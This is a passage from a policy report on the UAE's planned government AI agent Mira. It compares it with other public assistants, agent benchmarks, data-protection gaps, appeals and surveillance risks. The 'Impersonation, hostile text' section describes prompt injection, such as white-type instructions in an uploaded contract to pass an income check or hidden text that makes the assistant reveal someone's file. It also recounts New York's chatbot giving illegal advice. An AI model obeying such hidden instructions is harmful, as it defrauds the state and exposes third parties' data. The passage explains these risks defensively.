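The UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Integrates Generative AI into Call Centre* (2026) gives more detailed results for a smaller service. The ministry's call centre beat its target on every measure in the first half of 2026. It resolved 97.11 per cent of enquiries at the first contact, callers waited eight seconds on average, 1.88 per cent hung up before anyone answered, and customer happiness was 95.43 per cent.

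The AI there transcribes calls, judges callers' mood from their voice and words, gives employees feedback, and answers written questions at any hour, including questions about the ministry's PDF guides. Much of this helps an employee who is still on the line. The results therefore reflect people and software working together, whereas Mira is supposed to handle most requests without an employee.

The ministry credits AI for the results, but it compares them only with its own targets. A target of 90 per cent doesn't show how the centre performed before it introduced AI. If the centre already resolved 96 per cent of enquiries, the technology added about one percentage point, but if it resolved 80 per cent, the gain was large. Earlier figures would help, but the ministry could have tested the effect more reliably by sending some calls at random to employees without the new tools and comparing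 the results.

The ministry did not explain how it decided that an enquiry was "resolved", or give the number of calls. Call centres often count an enquiry as resolved if the person doesn't call again within a few days, so someone who gave up counts as a success. The ministry's callers also tend to want information about payments and rules, which is much easier to handle in a single conversation than a family's first residence application.

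### Assistants that answer questions

Britain's GOV.UK Chat is the best-documented assistant of this kind. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's website, released it in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026. Users ask questions in everyday language, and the software writes answers from relevant passages it finds in 80,000 pages of official guidance. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) calls it the biggest change in how people use government content since the website opened in 2012.

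GDS spent about three years on development before the launch. It ran two public pilots with more than 10,000 users and 26,000 questions, according to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76 per cent in the earliest test to 90 per cent in the latest, as judged by subject experts and automated tools. In a survey of app users, 73 per cent found GOV.UK Chat useful and 64 per cent were satisfied with it.

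GOV.UK Chat answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots* (2026). If 90 per cent of those answers were accurate, about 79 per cent of in-scope questions received an accurate answer. That rate is respectable for a tool that points people to guidance, but it would be far too low for one that submits applications.

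GDS's testing methods are at least as relevant to the UAE as its scores. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes six criteria for judging answers, including whether each one strictly follows the official text. GDS staff also try to provoke bad answers, and people review samples of live conversations. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people who cannot afford an adviser, put common tax questions to the assistant. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* reports some encouraging results and some limitations.

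Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the GOV.UK app had 563,000 registered users at the launch, or about one British adult in a hundred. They have to opt in to use the assistant. These users are probably more comfortable with technology than most people, so satisfaction could fall as the audience grows.

The British government is interested in moving GOV.UK Chat "from providing answers to performing actions", a phrase quoted in Biometric Update's *Chatbots to assume active role in government operations*. In a separate pilot, the government is working with Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, on an agent that guides people through government processes, starting with finding work. This pilot is closer to Mira, but its announcement describes aims and reports no results.

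A government chatbot that is tested less thoroughly can mislead people about the law, as New York City's did. In October 2023 the city released a chatbot on MyCity, its website for business owners, to explain local rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup found the chatbot saying that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The city kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, and in January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

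The models of 2026 are much better than the one behind MyCity, so MyCity's error rate is a poor guide to Mira's. Journalists found MyCity's mistakes because they could type in questions and compare the answers with published law. Outsiders will find it much harder to check an agent that works with people's private files, since only the applicant and the government will see most of its mistakes.

Two other governments opened general assistants in the second half of 2026, and both limited them to giving information. America.gov, which the US government built with Google, draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits and eligibility, but it cannot yet file an application (The News International, *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services*, 2026). Singapore began testing a chatbot in August and told the public that it does not replace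 helplines or officers (CNA, *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026). These governments have large technology budgets and still started with answers, whereas the UAE plans to go further in its first release.

### Assistants that complete transactions

Ukraine's Diia.AI is the closest public comparison with Mira. Diia is the country's government app and web portal, with about 24 million users. In September 2025, Ukraine added an assistant to the portal that could advise on services and provide one of them, an income certificate. By March 2026 it could advise on more than 150 services but still provided only that one, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026). More than 200,000 people had used it and received over 6,000 certificates.

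That is about three certificates for every 100 users, so the number of users can far exceed the number of completed transactions. The other 97 didn't necessarily fail to get what they wanted, because many probably had a question or needed a document the assistant could not issue.

The assistant launched in the phone app on 14 May 2026 with three services: issuing residence certificates for adults, issuing them for children, and paying traffic fines. It runs on Google's Gemini model, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026). Fedorov, the digital minister when the portal assistant launched, wrote that the system keeps state register data away from the cloud model and filters users' questions for harmful content.

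People took up the Diia app's assistant quickly. Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister, told RBC-Ukraine in June that 100,000 people had used it in the first 24 hours and almost 2 million within two weeks. The first-month total was 3 million, or about one in eight of Diia's users, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). The ministry counted people rather than certificates or payments, so these figures do not give a success rate, and some people may have opened the chat only once out of curiosity.

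Diia.AI's services are all simple. To issue a residence certificate, the software copies facts from a register into a standard document, and nobody has to decide whether the person deserves it. For a fine, the assistant sends a notice and a payment link, and the person decides whether to pay. Diia.AI is good evidence that an assistant can deliver documents the state already holds, which covers several of Sheikh Mohammed's examples, but it doesn't show that an assistant can handle a residence permit.

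Ukraine has also moved slowly, taking eight months to go from the first service to the next three. When the portal's assistant gained a voice feature in July, the income certificate was still the only document that *Just say your request* (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026) listed as available to order through it. Koval said the priority was to collect feedback and improve the system, with more services to follow gradually. Ukraine is fighting a war and has less money than the UAE, so its pace does not limit what the UAE can do. But officials in Abu Dhabi and Dubai plan to go from the first group of services to all of them in about nine months.

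Mira may not need to cover every government service to help most people. If a few services account for most requests, 20 well-tested ones would be more useful in 2027 than several hundred that work only some of the time.

Diia.AI was still in public beta testing when it reached the app. Users can like or dislike its answers, which helps developers find confusing ones, but people cannot report an error they haven't noticed. razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* reports that nobody had publicly announced an independent audit by May 2026, and points out that a mistake could make someone miss a deadline or a payment. InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) reports that Ukraine next plans to offer people benefits before they ask, with the first such service planned for the end of 2026.

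Albania has a similar assistant, Diella, on its e-Albania portal. The country's information agency developed it with Microsoft and introduced it in January 2025. People ask for a document by text or voice, and the portal issues it with an electronic stamp. By the government's count, Diella had helped issue about 36,600 documents by September 2025. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella a "minister" for public procurement, which drew attention around the world but doesn't show how well the assistant serves the public.

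Albania's earlier experience with its e-Albania portal is more relevant to the UAE. In May 2022 the government made the portal the only way to apply for most services and closed the in-person counters. In July a cyberattack forced it to take the portal offline, which left people with no other way to apply for those services. If Mira becomes the "exclusive" platform, as one newspaper headline described it, an outage could have the same effect.

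| System | What it does | Published scale | Published quality | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOV.UK Chat, UK | Answers questions | 10,000 users in pilots | 90 per cent accuracy; 64 per cent of users satisfied | In the GOV.UK app since May 2026 |
| MyCity chatbot, New York | Answered questions about business rules | Unknown | Journalists found illegal advice | Mayor announced its closure in January 2026 |
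| America.gov, US | Answers questions | More than 29,000 sources | Unknown | Open since September 2026 |
| Diia.AI, Ukraine | Answers questions and completes a few simple services | 3 million app users in the first month | No error rate | App version opened as a public test in May 2026 |
| Diella, Albania | Answers questions and issues documents | About 36,600 documents by September 2025 | No error rate | On e-Albania since January 2025 |

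The British government has published accuracy figures for an assistant that only answers questions. The two governments in the table whose assistants complete transactions have published only counts of users or documents. There is therefore no public error rate from a comparable national service for the kind of work Mira will do.

### Tests of agents on customer service

Laboratory tests fill part of this gap. The best known for rule-bound service work is τ²-bench, which the US software company Sierra published in 2025. An AI agent plays a customer service employee at an airline, a shop or a telecoms company, and another AI model plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy, a database and a set of tools. At the end, the software checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, so an agent that refunds a ticket against the rules fails the task even if it was polite.

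Scores have risen quickly. In 2024 the best models completed fewer than half the tasks in an earlier version of the airline and shop tests. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 99.3 per cent of the telecoms tasks and 91.9 per cent of the shop tasks. Several newer models have come out since, so following a short, clear policy is unlikely to be Mira's main problem.

Agents have more trouble when they must find the right rule themselves. In March 2026 Sierra added a banking test in which the agent has to search about 700 connected documents before it acts. The best model then available completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but the tests show that an agent works best when the rules are short, complete and given to it directly. A government entity that tidies up its procedures before connecting to Mira may therefore gain more than one that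 waits for a better model.

The tests are too small to distinguish an agent that is right 99 per cent of the time from one that is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The airline part of τ²-bench has only 50 tasks, and the shop and telecoms parts have about 114 each. The simulated customers also write in English and deal with one company, whereas Mira's users will write in many languages and need services from several public bodies.

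Consistency is another concern. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of completing a task will succeed eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time. This is a bigger problem for a government than for a shop, because a government should treat people with identical cases the same way.

### Arabic dialects and residents' languages

Many of the UAE's foreign residents speak Hindi, Urdu, Malayalam, Bengali or Tagalog at home. Emiratis speak Gulf Arabic, which differs from the formal Arabic of official documents.

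The leading models answer general-knowledge questions almost equally well across the larger languages. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored close to 90 per cent on Arabic, Hindi and Bengali translations of a standard exam. But the exam questions are carefully written, while a request to Mira may be a hurried voice message that mixes two languages.

Tests with local material are harder. In November 2025 OpenAI published IndQA, a set of 2,278 questions about Indian culture and everyday life in 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Malayalam. GPT-5 scored about 35 per cent, which understates its ability because the developers kept only questions that earlier models had got wrong. On FilBench, a 2025 test of Filipino languages including Tagalog, the highest score was 72 per cent, by GPT-4o, which is now an old model. None of these tests covers Urdu.

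AL-QASIDA, a 2025 study of several Arabic dialects, found that language models understand dialect better than they write it and tend to reply in formal Arabic. This may not matter much for Mira, since most Arabic speakers can read a formal reply, although some older or less educated users might struggle. In January 2026, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Alyah, a test of the Emirati dialect with more than 1,000 questions on subjects such as greetings, proverbs and poetry. A good score would show that a model is familiar with the dialect, but not that it can handle a task such as a passport renewal in it.

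The UAE government could build a more suitable test. The Open Data Institute in London has created CitizenQuery-UK, a set of citizens' questions about government for comparing AI models. It has released the questions and code and plans to add Welsh. A UAE version could give Mira the same 500 requests in each language and compare how many it completes correctly. An average over all users could mask poor results in less common languages. If 80 per cent of requests came in Arabic and English and succeeded 98 per cent of the time, and the rest succeeded 85 per cent of the time, the average would still be above 95 per cent.

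### How small errors add up

A request might have five steps: understand what the person wants, find their records, fill in the form, take the payment and send the application to the right entity. If each step works 98 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all five will work about 90 per cent of the time (0.98⁵). With ten steps, that falls to about 82 per cent. To reach 99 per cent over five steps, each step has to work about 99.8 per cent of the time.

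Failures are often linked. A wrong date of birth in a person's file can cause the eligibility check, the form and the payment to fail together. When failures cluster like this, more requests go through without a problem, up to 98 per cent in this example. But a single fault may affect thousands of people at once, such as everyone whose name a system spells in a particular way.

Even a low error rate can affect many people when a service handles millions of transactions. At a hypothetical error rate of 1 per cent, the labour ministry's 16 million transactions in six months would include 160,000 errors, or almost 900 a day. At 0.1 per cent there would be 16,000. The ministry's real rate is unknown and could be lower than either. A fair comparison would also need employees' error rate on the same transactions.

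Checks can improve these numbers a great deal. If the software catches and corrects four out of five failures at each step, the reliability of a step rises from 98 to 99.6 per cent, and all five steps succeed about 98 per cent of the time. Some checks are easy, such as confirming that a passport number has the right format or that a payment arrived. It is harder to check whether the software understood the request, because a form can be filled in correctly and still be for the wrong service.

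Asking the person to confirm also helps, but only with errors they can see. Most people will spot a misspelled name or the wrong child. They are less likely to notice that Mira chose a two-year permit when they qualified for a longer one, and they cannot see mistakes that happen after they confirm. People also tend to approve screens without reading them, especially when the first 20 were correct. A short summary of what will change and what it will cost would probably catch more errors than a full copy of the form.

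Checks also create work for employees. A check that caught 90 per cent of the 160,000 errors but wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the correct transactions would leave employees with about 461,000 cases to review in six months. More than two thirds of those cases would have nothing wrong. At five minutes a case, the reviews would occupy roughly 27 people every day of the week. This is affordable, and it would reduce the number of errors from 160,000 to 16,000. The government could focus the reviews on transactions that are expensive or hard to reverse and let harmless requests, such as one for a copy of a certificate, go through without review.

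### Measuring Mira's success

Al Marri has suggested the clearest measures so far for Mira: time saved, ease of use, trust, and the effect on productivity and quality of life. Al Bayan reports that he also thinks success requires data privacy, accurate transactions, human oversight and a way to reach an employee. Accuracy should be measured too, because a fast and pleasant service can still issue the wrong permit.

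The government already has figures that come near some of these measures, but none that would settle them.

| Measure | Figure that would test it | Nearest figure so far |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Median time from the first request to the final result, including waiting, before and after Mira | The industry ministry's "five days to five minutes" for some transactions |
| Ease | Share of people who finish without calling, starting again or visiting an office, by language and age | The finance ministry's 97.11 per cent resolved at first contact |
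| Trust | Share of people who choose Mira again when another channel is open | BCG's survey, which measures satisfaction with digital services in general |
| Productivity | Hours that people and companies spend on government paperwork, from a repeated survey | The industry ministry's estimate of hours its own employees save |
| Accuracy | Share of a random sample of completed transactions that independent reviewers find correct | No published figure |

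Trust is the easiest outcome to misread. If other channels close, almost everyone will use Mira, so high usage won't show that people trust it. Productivity is the hardest to measure, because a company's output depends on far more than its paperwork.

The phased launch lets the government compare Mira fairly with existing services. In the first weeks, it could invite a random half of the people whose passports are about to expire to renew through Mira, leave the others with the existing service, and compare times, errors and complaints. Comparing the first volunteers with everyone else would be less reliable, because volunteers are likely to have better digital skills and simpler cases. Before March 2027, the government also needs to record how long each service takes and how often it goes wrong, because those figures will be much harder to reconstruct once people have moved to Mira.

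## What protects a person's data, and what happens when Mira is wrong?

The UAE's general law on personal data does not apply to government bodies, so people who use Mira will depend mostly on narrower laws, the government's own policies, and how tightly its engineers limit what the assistant can open. These safeguards matter more for Mira than for earlier services because it will work with records from many bodies at once and act on them, and some of its actions will be wrong.

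### What one assistant could see

In his post of 23 November, which the news site 24.ae reproduced, Sheikh Mohammed wrote that Mira "knows the customer". To help the people in his examples, it would need to read passport and identity files, medical appointments, a child's school results, an investor's contracts and a pensioner's payments. The residence services due in March add visa history and, for many people, their employer's name.

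Different bodies hold these records now. An employee of the pension authority can open a pension file but has no reason to see a school report. Most of the records also reveal little on their own. But suppose a man's files show six appointments at a cancer clinic, a work contract that ends in June, and a residence permit that depends on the contract. Anyone who could read all three would know he is probably ill, may soon lose his job and might then have to leave the country.

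Ministries' data was never completely separate, since they have had systems for exchanging it for about a decade. But engineers usually build these links for a known purpose, such as checking a trade licence. Mira needs much wider access, because nobody knows in advance what a person will ask. The government could reduce the risk by giving Mira access to one record per request, then withdrawing that access. It could also give Mira standing access to everything, which would be simpler to build but far more dangerous in a breach. Officials have not announced which they chose.

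Conversations with Mira will give the government a kind of record that no ministry has had before, because people who talk to an assistant tend to explain themselves instead of just entering a name and a date. A woman might ask how to keep her residence permit if she leaves her husband, months before she tells anyone else. The November announcements did not cover how long the government will keep these conversations or who may read them.

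Officials also want Mira to act before people ask. An editorial in The National described the government's target as predicting people's needs and meeting them before they arise. To do that, software has to check the records of people who have requested nothing. A passport reminder requires only the expiry date, but guessing that a couple will soon want a school place takes much more data, and the same analysis could reveal things they would prefer to keep private.

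### What the personal data law covers

Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 took effect on 2 January 2022. In its official English version, the UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), it gives people several rights that would be useful to someone dealing with an AI agent:

- They can ask which decisions about them came from automated processing (Article 13).
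- They can have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay" (Article 15).
- They can make an organisation pause its use of data while it checks a disputed fact (Article 16).
- They can object to an automated decision, especially one that affects them legally or harms them, and ask for a human being to review it (Article 18).
- They can complain to the data regulator (Article 24).

Article 2 removes most of this for government services. The decree-law does not apply to "government data", to "governmental entities which control or process personal data", or to personal data that the security and judicial authorities hold. A ministry that runs an agent falls under the second exclusion and probably the first.

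Lawyers generally read the decree-law as excluding government bodies. Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* lists government entities and government data as outside its scope, and the legal research service DataGuidance says the law does not apply to public entities. Herbert Smith Freehills' *New data protection law introduced in the UAE* refers more cautiously to "certain government entities", but Article 2 contains no such qualification. The UAE Government's overview, *Data protection laws*, calls the decree-law an integrated framework that protects the privacy of individuals in the UAE, which is accurate for their dealings with many companies but not with ministries.

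How the decree-law applies to the companies behind FedAI is less certain. It covers companies that the government owns or partly owns, and it requires any "processor" that handles data for someone else to protect the data and erase it afterwards, among other duties. A cloud company that stores residence files may not count as a processor, because a processor must work for a "controller", which has to be a person or an "establishment", and ministries do not fit easily into either category. The files are also likely to count as government data, although the decree-law does not define that term. The government could settle the matter by writing the same duties into its contracts with the 17 partners, but officials have not published those contracts.

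Extending the law to ministries would help only to a limited extent, because organisations may process data without consent to protect the public interest or fulfil a duty under another law, and most government work would qualify. Article 18 also removes the right to object if the person has already consented to automated processing. If tapping "confirm" in Mira counted as consent, users could lose that right by using the service normally, though they could still ask for a human review.

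Baker McKenzie notes that the decree-law borrows heavily from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, but the European law covers public authorities, while the decree-law excludes the state. European governments still process tax and immigration records without asking permission, but people can complain about them to an independent regulator.

Even for companies, the decree-law has been slow to take effect. It leaves many details to executive regulations, which Herbert Smith Freehills expected by 20 March 2022 but the government had not issued by early 2025. Companies will have six months to comply once the regulations are issued, and the Cabinet must also issue a separate decision listing violations and penalties.

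### Stronger rules for health records

A separate law, Federal Law 2 of 2019 on information technology in health care, covers health data. It requires confidentiality, restricts the use of patients' information without their consent, and forbids sending health data abroad, with some exceptions. It appears to cover public hospitals as well as private ones, so it protects patients more than the general data protection law does.

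The law predates assistants like Mira, and it is not obvious how it applies to them. A hospital has to keep an appointment confidential, but it is unclear whether an assistant run by another part of the government has the same duty once the hospital has shared the appointment with it. It is also unclear whether a patient who asks Mira about a clinic visit has agreed to let it read the rest of their file. The ban on transfers could also limit the choice of AI model, because a question about someone's treatment should not normally go to a data centre in another country.

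On 18 May 2026 the Cabinet approved the drafting of a federal law on AI in health care. According to Dubai Media Office, the law will cover data governance, safety standards, legal liability and patients' rights, but the office's report gives no date for it. If the law is enacted before Mira's health services are complete, a patient could have clearer rights over an AI error than someone applying for a residence permit.

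### What the 2026 policies add

The April policies on data sharing and digital records, and the May framework for agents, also set rules for ministries. The data-sharing policy is meant to safeguard "privacy and information security", Dubai Media Office reports.

These measures mostly tell government bodies how to work with each other. They could protect people well if those bodies follow them, and good records would prevent many errors. But as reported, they do not give people a right to see who has opened a file, and the May framework has no rule on appeals or compensation.

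In January, Maryam Al Hammadi, the Secretary General of the Cabinet, told a World Economic Forum session that AI may inform decisions but "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human", according to the UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The UAE Government's *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* promises privacy, an understanding of how AI systems make decisions, and human oversight to correct errors and biases. Taken literally, Al Hammadi's principle would bar Mira from refusing anyone by itself. That principle is hard to reconcile with the "autonomous execution and decision-making" that Sheikh Mohammed announced three months later, unless a person remains answerable for each decision the software makes.

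Consultants see a gap between such principles and daily practice across the Gulf. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, Aben Pagar, head of digital risk consulting at Konexo, says that many governance frameworks are well written at a strategic level but still maturing in day-to-day operations. He argues that every AI system needs a named owner, and that people should be able to get an explanation of a decision and, where necessary, challenge it. Pagar sells advice on this subject, but people could easily check whether each agent has an owner if the government published the owner's name before the public started to use it.

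### Who can inspect or penalise a ministry?

The most likely supervisor is the new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. It has absorbed the Data Office, the regulator that was to enforce the decree-law, and it has to make federal entities comply with data standards. So it might supervise ministries under its own mandate, even though the decree-law does not allow the data regulator to do so.

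The authority's independence is doubtful, though. It is responsible for increasing data sharing and the use of AI, and its chairman, Al Olama, leads the technology side of the agentic AI programme. If it also ends up operating Mira, it would have to investigate itself. It could still find and fix technical faults quickly, but it would be less likely to tell the Cabinet that a popular service should stop.

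Other bodies provide some oversight. The UAE Accountability Authority audits federal entities, members of the Federal National Council can question ministers, and the National Human Rights Institution can receive complaints. The Cabinet can discipline or replace the head of an entity. Federal cybercrime law also punishes people who break into government systems or disclose confidential government data, which should deter a dishonest employee or a hacker. None of these can replace a specialist regulator with the power to inspect the logs, test an agent and order a ministry to change it.

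Public criticism is a weaker check in the UAE than in some other countries. Journalists in New York exposed the faults of the city's chatbot by publishing its answers. The UAE's cybercrime law punishes false news and online content that damages the state's reputation. Human Rights Watch and other organisations have criticised these provisions as vague and sweeping. A resident whose right to stay depends on the government may hesitate to post a screenshot of one of Mira's mistakes.

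### A residence renewal wrongly refused

Suppose a freelance translator in Sharjah sponsors her own residence permit, which depends on a separate freelance permit from the labour ministry. The ministry's records wrongly show that her freelance permit has ended, because someone attached another woman's cancellation to her file. When she asks Mira to renew her residence, the identity authority's software reads that record, and Mira tells her that the authority has refused.

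Judging by the reports of the May framework and the November announcements, the government has not published a rule for Mira on the points marked in the right-hand column of the table. General laws may fill some of these gaps.

| Question | What probably applies | No rule announced for Mira on |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the decision? | The identity authority, which has the power to grant or refuse residence | Whether its software may refuse without an employee |
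| What record exists? | Logs of the agents' work, if the planned Agent Control Tower collects them | How long the government keeps the logs, and whether the applicant can see them |
| How does she learn the reason? | The practical guide calls for a clear final result | Whether she learns which record and which rule led to the refusal |
| Where does she complain? | The guide lets her object, and the authority already takes complaints | A deadline for the answer, and her status while she waits |
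| Who pays for the harm? | General civil law on compensation | Refunds, fines and losses that follow from an agent's mistake |

The reason is the most important of these for her. She can find the mistake in a minute if Mira shows her that the labour ministry lists her freelance permit as cancelled. If it shows only that she "does not meet the requirements", she may spend weeks collecting proof of income that nobody disputes. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with the real cause, so the reason should come from the system that applied the rule, and Mira should only put it into plain words.

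Responsibility is harder to assign. The labour ministry kept the wrong record, the identity authority relied on it, and Mira passed on the result. Pagar's proposal to give each system one owner might not help, because all three owners could show that their software had worked correctly. The employee who takes over her case at the identity authority may also be unable to correct the labour ministry's file. The government could avoid this by making the body that refused her responsible for getting the record fixed, wherever the error began.

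Delay can also harm her, because software can refuse an application in seconds but an employee may need days to review her objection. The UAE fines people who stay after their permission ends, usually after a grace period, and in recent years the fine has been 50 dirhams (about $14) a day. If the correction came three weeks after the grace period ended, she would owe 1,050 dirhams for a mistake she did not make. An expired permit can also cause trouble with banks and landlords. Keeping her old permit valid until a person has decided her objection would prevent much of this harm.

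The decree-law on personal data is a useful model for the deadline. It gives people 30 days to contest a data regulator's decision in writing, and gives the regulator 30 days to reply. Even 30 days would be slow for residence cases, but it would be better than having no fixed limit.

She could also go to court. The UAE's constitution lets federal courts hear administrative disputes between individuals and the federal government, and Emirati civil law generally requires whoever causes harm to pay compensation. But few people will hire a lawyer over 1,050 dirhams. She would also need evidence of what the software did, which the government holds. Automatic refunds would be cheaper for both sides and would give ministries a reason to look for errors that affect many people.

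Commentators in the UAE have raised the same issue. In an interview about AI policy that Aletihad published on 31 August, Sumaya Al Hajeri asked, "Who is accountable when an AI system takes an action or produces an outcome?" and called for practical frameworks for accountability and automated decisions.

### Impersonation, hostile text and shared failure

Some wrong actions will be caused deliberately. Alzaabi (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity, oversight and skills key as UAE advances AI ambitions, say experts* that specialists put cybersecurity and trusted data among the priorities for the government's agents.

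The simplest attack is a fake Mira. People already know the name, but nobody can use the real assistant until March, so a fraudster could publish an app called Mira and ask users to scan their identity cards. In August, the technology site tbreak relayed a UAE Cybersecurity Council warning that some AI tools found through online searches may exist to collect personal information without users' knowledge. The government can reduce this risk by announcing early where people will find the official version and what it will never ask for.

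A criminal could also impersonate the citizen. Someone who steals a phone and its PIN, or persuades the owner to approve a login, might reach health, pension and residence records through a single account. Before Mira, the same thief had to find each service and learn how to use it, although UAE Pass already gives access to many of them. Voices are now easy to copy, so Mira should not treat a familiar voice as proof of identity. It could require a new face check and a delay of a day or two for requests that are hard to undo, such as changing the account that receives a pension.

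A document can also mislead an agent if it contains text that the model treats as an instruction, which engineers call prompt injection. This can happen because language models process their instructions and the material they work on in much the same way. For example, an applicant might upload a tenancy contract with an instruction in white type to treat the income check as passed. Prompt injection is more worrying when it targets someone else, as when a letter from a dishonest agency contains hidden text that makes the assistant reveal the rest of the recipient's file.

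Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate this weakness. They can limit the damage by not giving the model that reads uploaded documents the power to approve anything, which it doesn't need. Ordinary software can apply the income rule to a figure from an official record, so a sentence hidden in an uploaded document would not affect the calculation. Pagar also lists manipulation of the models among the new cyber risks, alongside misuse and unintended behaviour.

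An article on company agents in Fortune (2026) compares them to "non-human insiders", which have no intentions of their own but can accumulate privileges and spread errors at machine speed. The comparison fits Mira. A ministry would not give a new employee access to every file, and the same caution would apply to an agent that needs only one. The article also notes that no organisation can have a person approve every action and still gain the productivity it wanted, so the limits have to be built into the system.

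The last risk is that a single fault could cut off access to every service through Mira at once. If Mira relies on UAE Pass, a login fault would lock everyone out of the assistant, even if the ministries' own systems were working. Cloud services can fail too. Amazon Web Services, one of FedAI's partners, had outages in the UAE during the conflict between Israel, the United States and Iran, according to Computer Weekly. Running copies of Mira in several data centres would help if a building or cable were damaged, but not if a faulty update reached every copy. People would then need another way to use government services.

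### The surveillance objection

Human rights organisations have also documented a danger from the state itself. In August 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, received text messages with a link that promised secrets about torture in the country's prisons. He sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, which found that the link would have installed spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group on his iPhone. Citizen Lab concluded that the Emirati government was likely operating the spyware. The authorities arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison in 2018.

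Human Rights Watch has repeatedly said that the UAE uses advanced technology to monitor public spaces, internet activity and people's phones. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former US intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack the phones of activists and foreign officials, and The New York Times reported that the Emirati messaging app ToTok was a spying tool. The Associated Press then found that G42, now one of FedAI's partners, was the registered shareholder of the company behind the app. ToTok's developers denied spying. In 2021 the UAE's foreign ministry said separate allegations that the country had targeted journalists and others with spyware were "categorically false".

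None of this shows that the government plans to use Mira for surveillance. The known cases involve spyware and messaging, and officials could presumably consult passport or pension records long before Mira was proposed. The objection is that combining records would make surveillance easier. An agency that wants to know about a critic's family, health, job and money may now have to ask several bodies to search their records. A system that combines every resident's records would make the same search quick and hard to notice, and Mira would add the questions the person had asked it. The decree-law excludes data that the security authorities hold, so it would not restrict how they use what they find.

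People may also change their behaviour even without proof of misuse. A worker who suspects that the government studies every conversation might not ask Mira how to report an employer. That would make the service less useful, especially when a private answer is valuable.

Supporters of the plan most often reply that the government controls the data. Al Hajeri argues that governments should keep control of critical data, infrastructure and AI capabilities to protect national interests. That is a good answer to worries about foreign companies and courts, but it doesn't help someone who is worried about the Emirati government.

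User confirmation has a similar limit, because it stops Mira from submitting an application the person doesn't want but doesn't stop anyone from reading their file. The human support described in the practical guide helps people correct mistakes, but few people who fear surveillance would raise that fear with a help desk.

The gains for ordinary users are a stronger reply, because they are large and most people never become targets. People who struggle with forms often have to show their passports, contracts and bank details to a relative, a colleague or a clerk in a private office. If Mira lets them apply alone, fewer people will see those papers. For many residents, this could improve everyday privacy more than any new law.

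But the government could provide these gains and still limit its access to people's data. Estonia, which has connected its public databases for more than 20 years, lets people see online which institutions have looked up their data, with exceptions such as criminal investigations. The UAE could offer the same through Mira, delete conversations once a request is complete, and require a judge's order before a security agency can search them. Officials have not announced any of these measures for Mira. Showing people who has looked up their data would be fairly cheap, since a well-run system has to log access anyway.

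### Whose agent is it?

Aisha Bin Bishr (2026) argues in *Mira is a milestone*, a newspaper column of 30 November, that people should control their AI agents. Bin Bishr used to lead Smart Dubai, the office that ran the emirate's digital government, and the column is a friendly warning about the next step rather than an objection to Mira.

The principle is harder to apply to Mira than to an assistant that people choose and pay for, because Mira will act for the person but belongs to the government. The two usually want the same thing, such as a correct renewal with little fuss, but not always. For example, a resident might ask for help with a renewal and mention that he has been doing weekend work without the right permit. A friend or a lawyer would keep this to himself, but a government employee might have to report it. Before people speak to Mira, they need to know whether it will keep such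 information private or report it, and the November announcements did not cover this.

Control could mean that a person can see which records Mira opened, refuse to let it open others, cancel an action before it takes effect, and turn off predictions. Abu Dhabi's AutoGov already provides some of this control by letting residents change its settings and override it. An applicant cannot have the final say on a residence permit, so the most they can expect there is an employee with the authority to change the result.

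People may also one day use their own AI agents to deal with Mira. An agent could check Mira's answers against the published rules and point out mistakes. That would give users more control than a settings page, but the government would have to let outside software connect, which creates its own security risks.

### Who could be left out?

Nearly everyone in the UAE has a smartphone, so few people will be excluded for lack of one. More will have a phone that is old, broken, shared or short of data. Some older Emiratis let their children manage their phones and passwords, but this arrangement fails if parent and child disagree about money or medical care. Mira will need to let one person act for another within clear limits, so that a daughter can book her father's clinic visit but not redirect his pension.

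For people who read poorly, Mira could be much better than a website. Many labourers and domestic workers read neither Arabic nor English, the languages of most official forms. They could check a permit or a contract without help if Mira understands their speech. Otherwise, they would be worse off than at a counter, where an employee can notice their confusion and fetch a colleague who speaks Hindi or Bengali.

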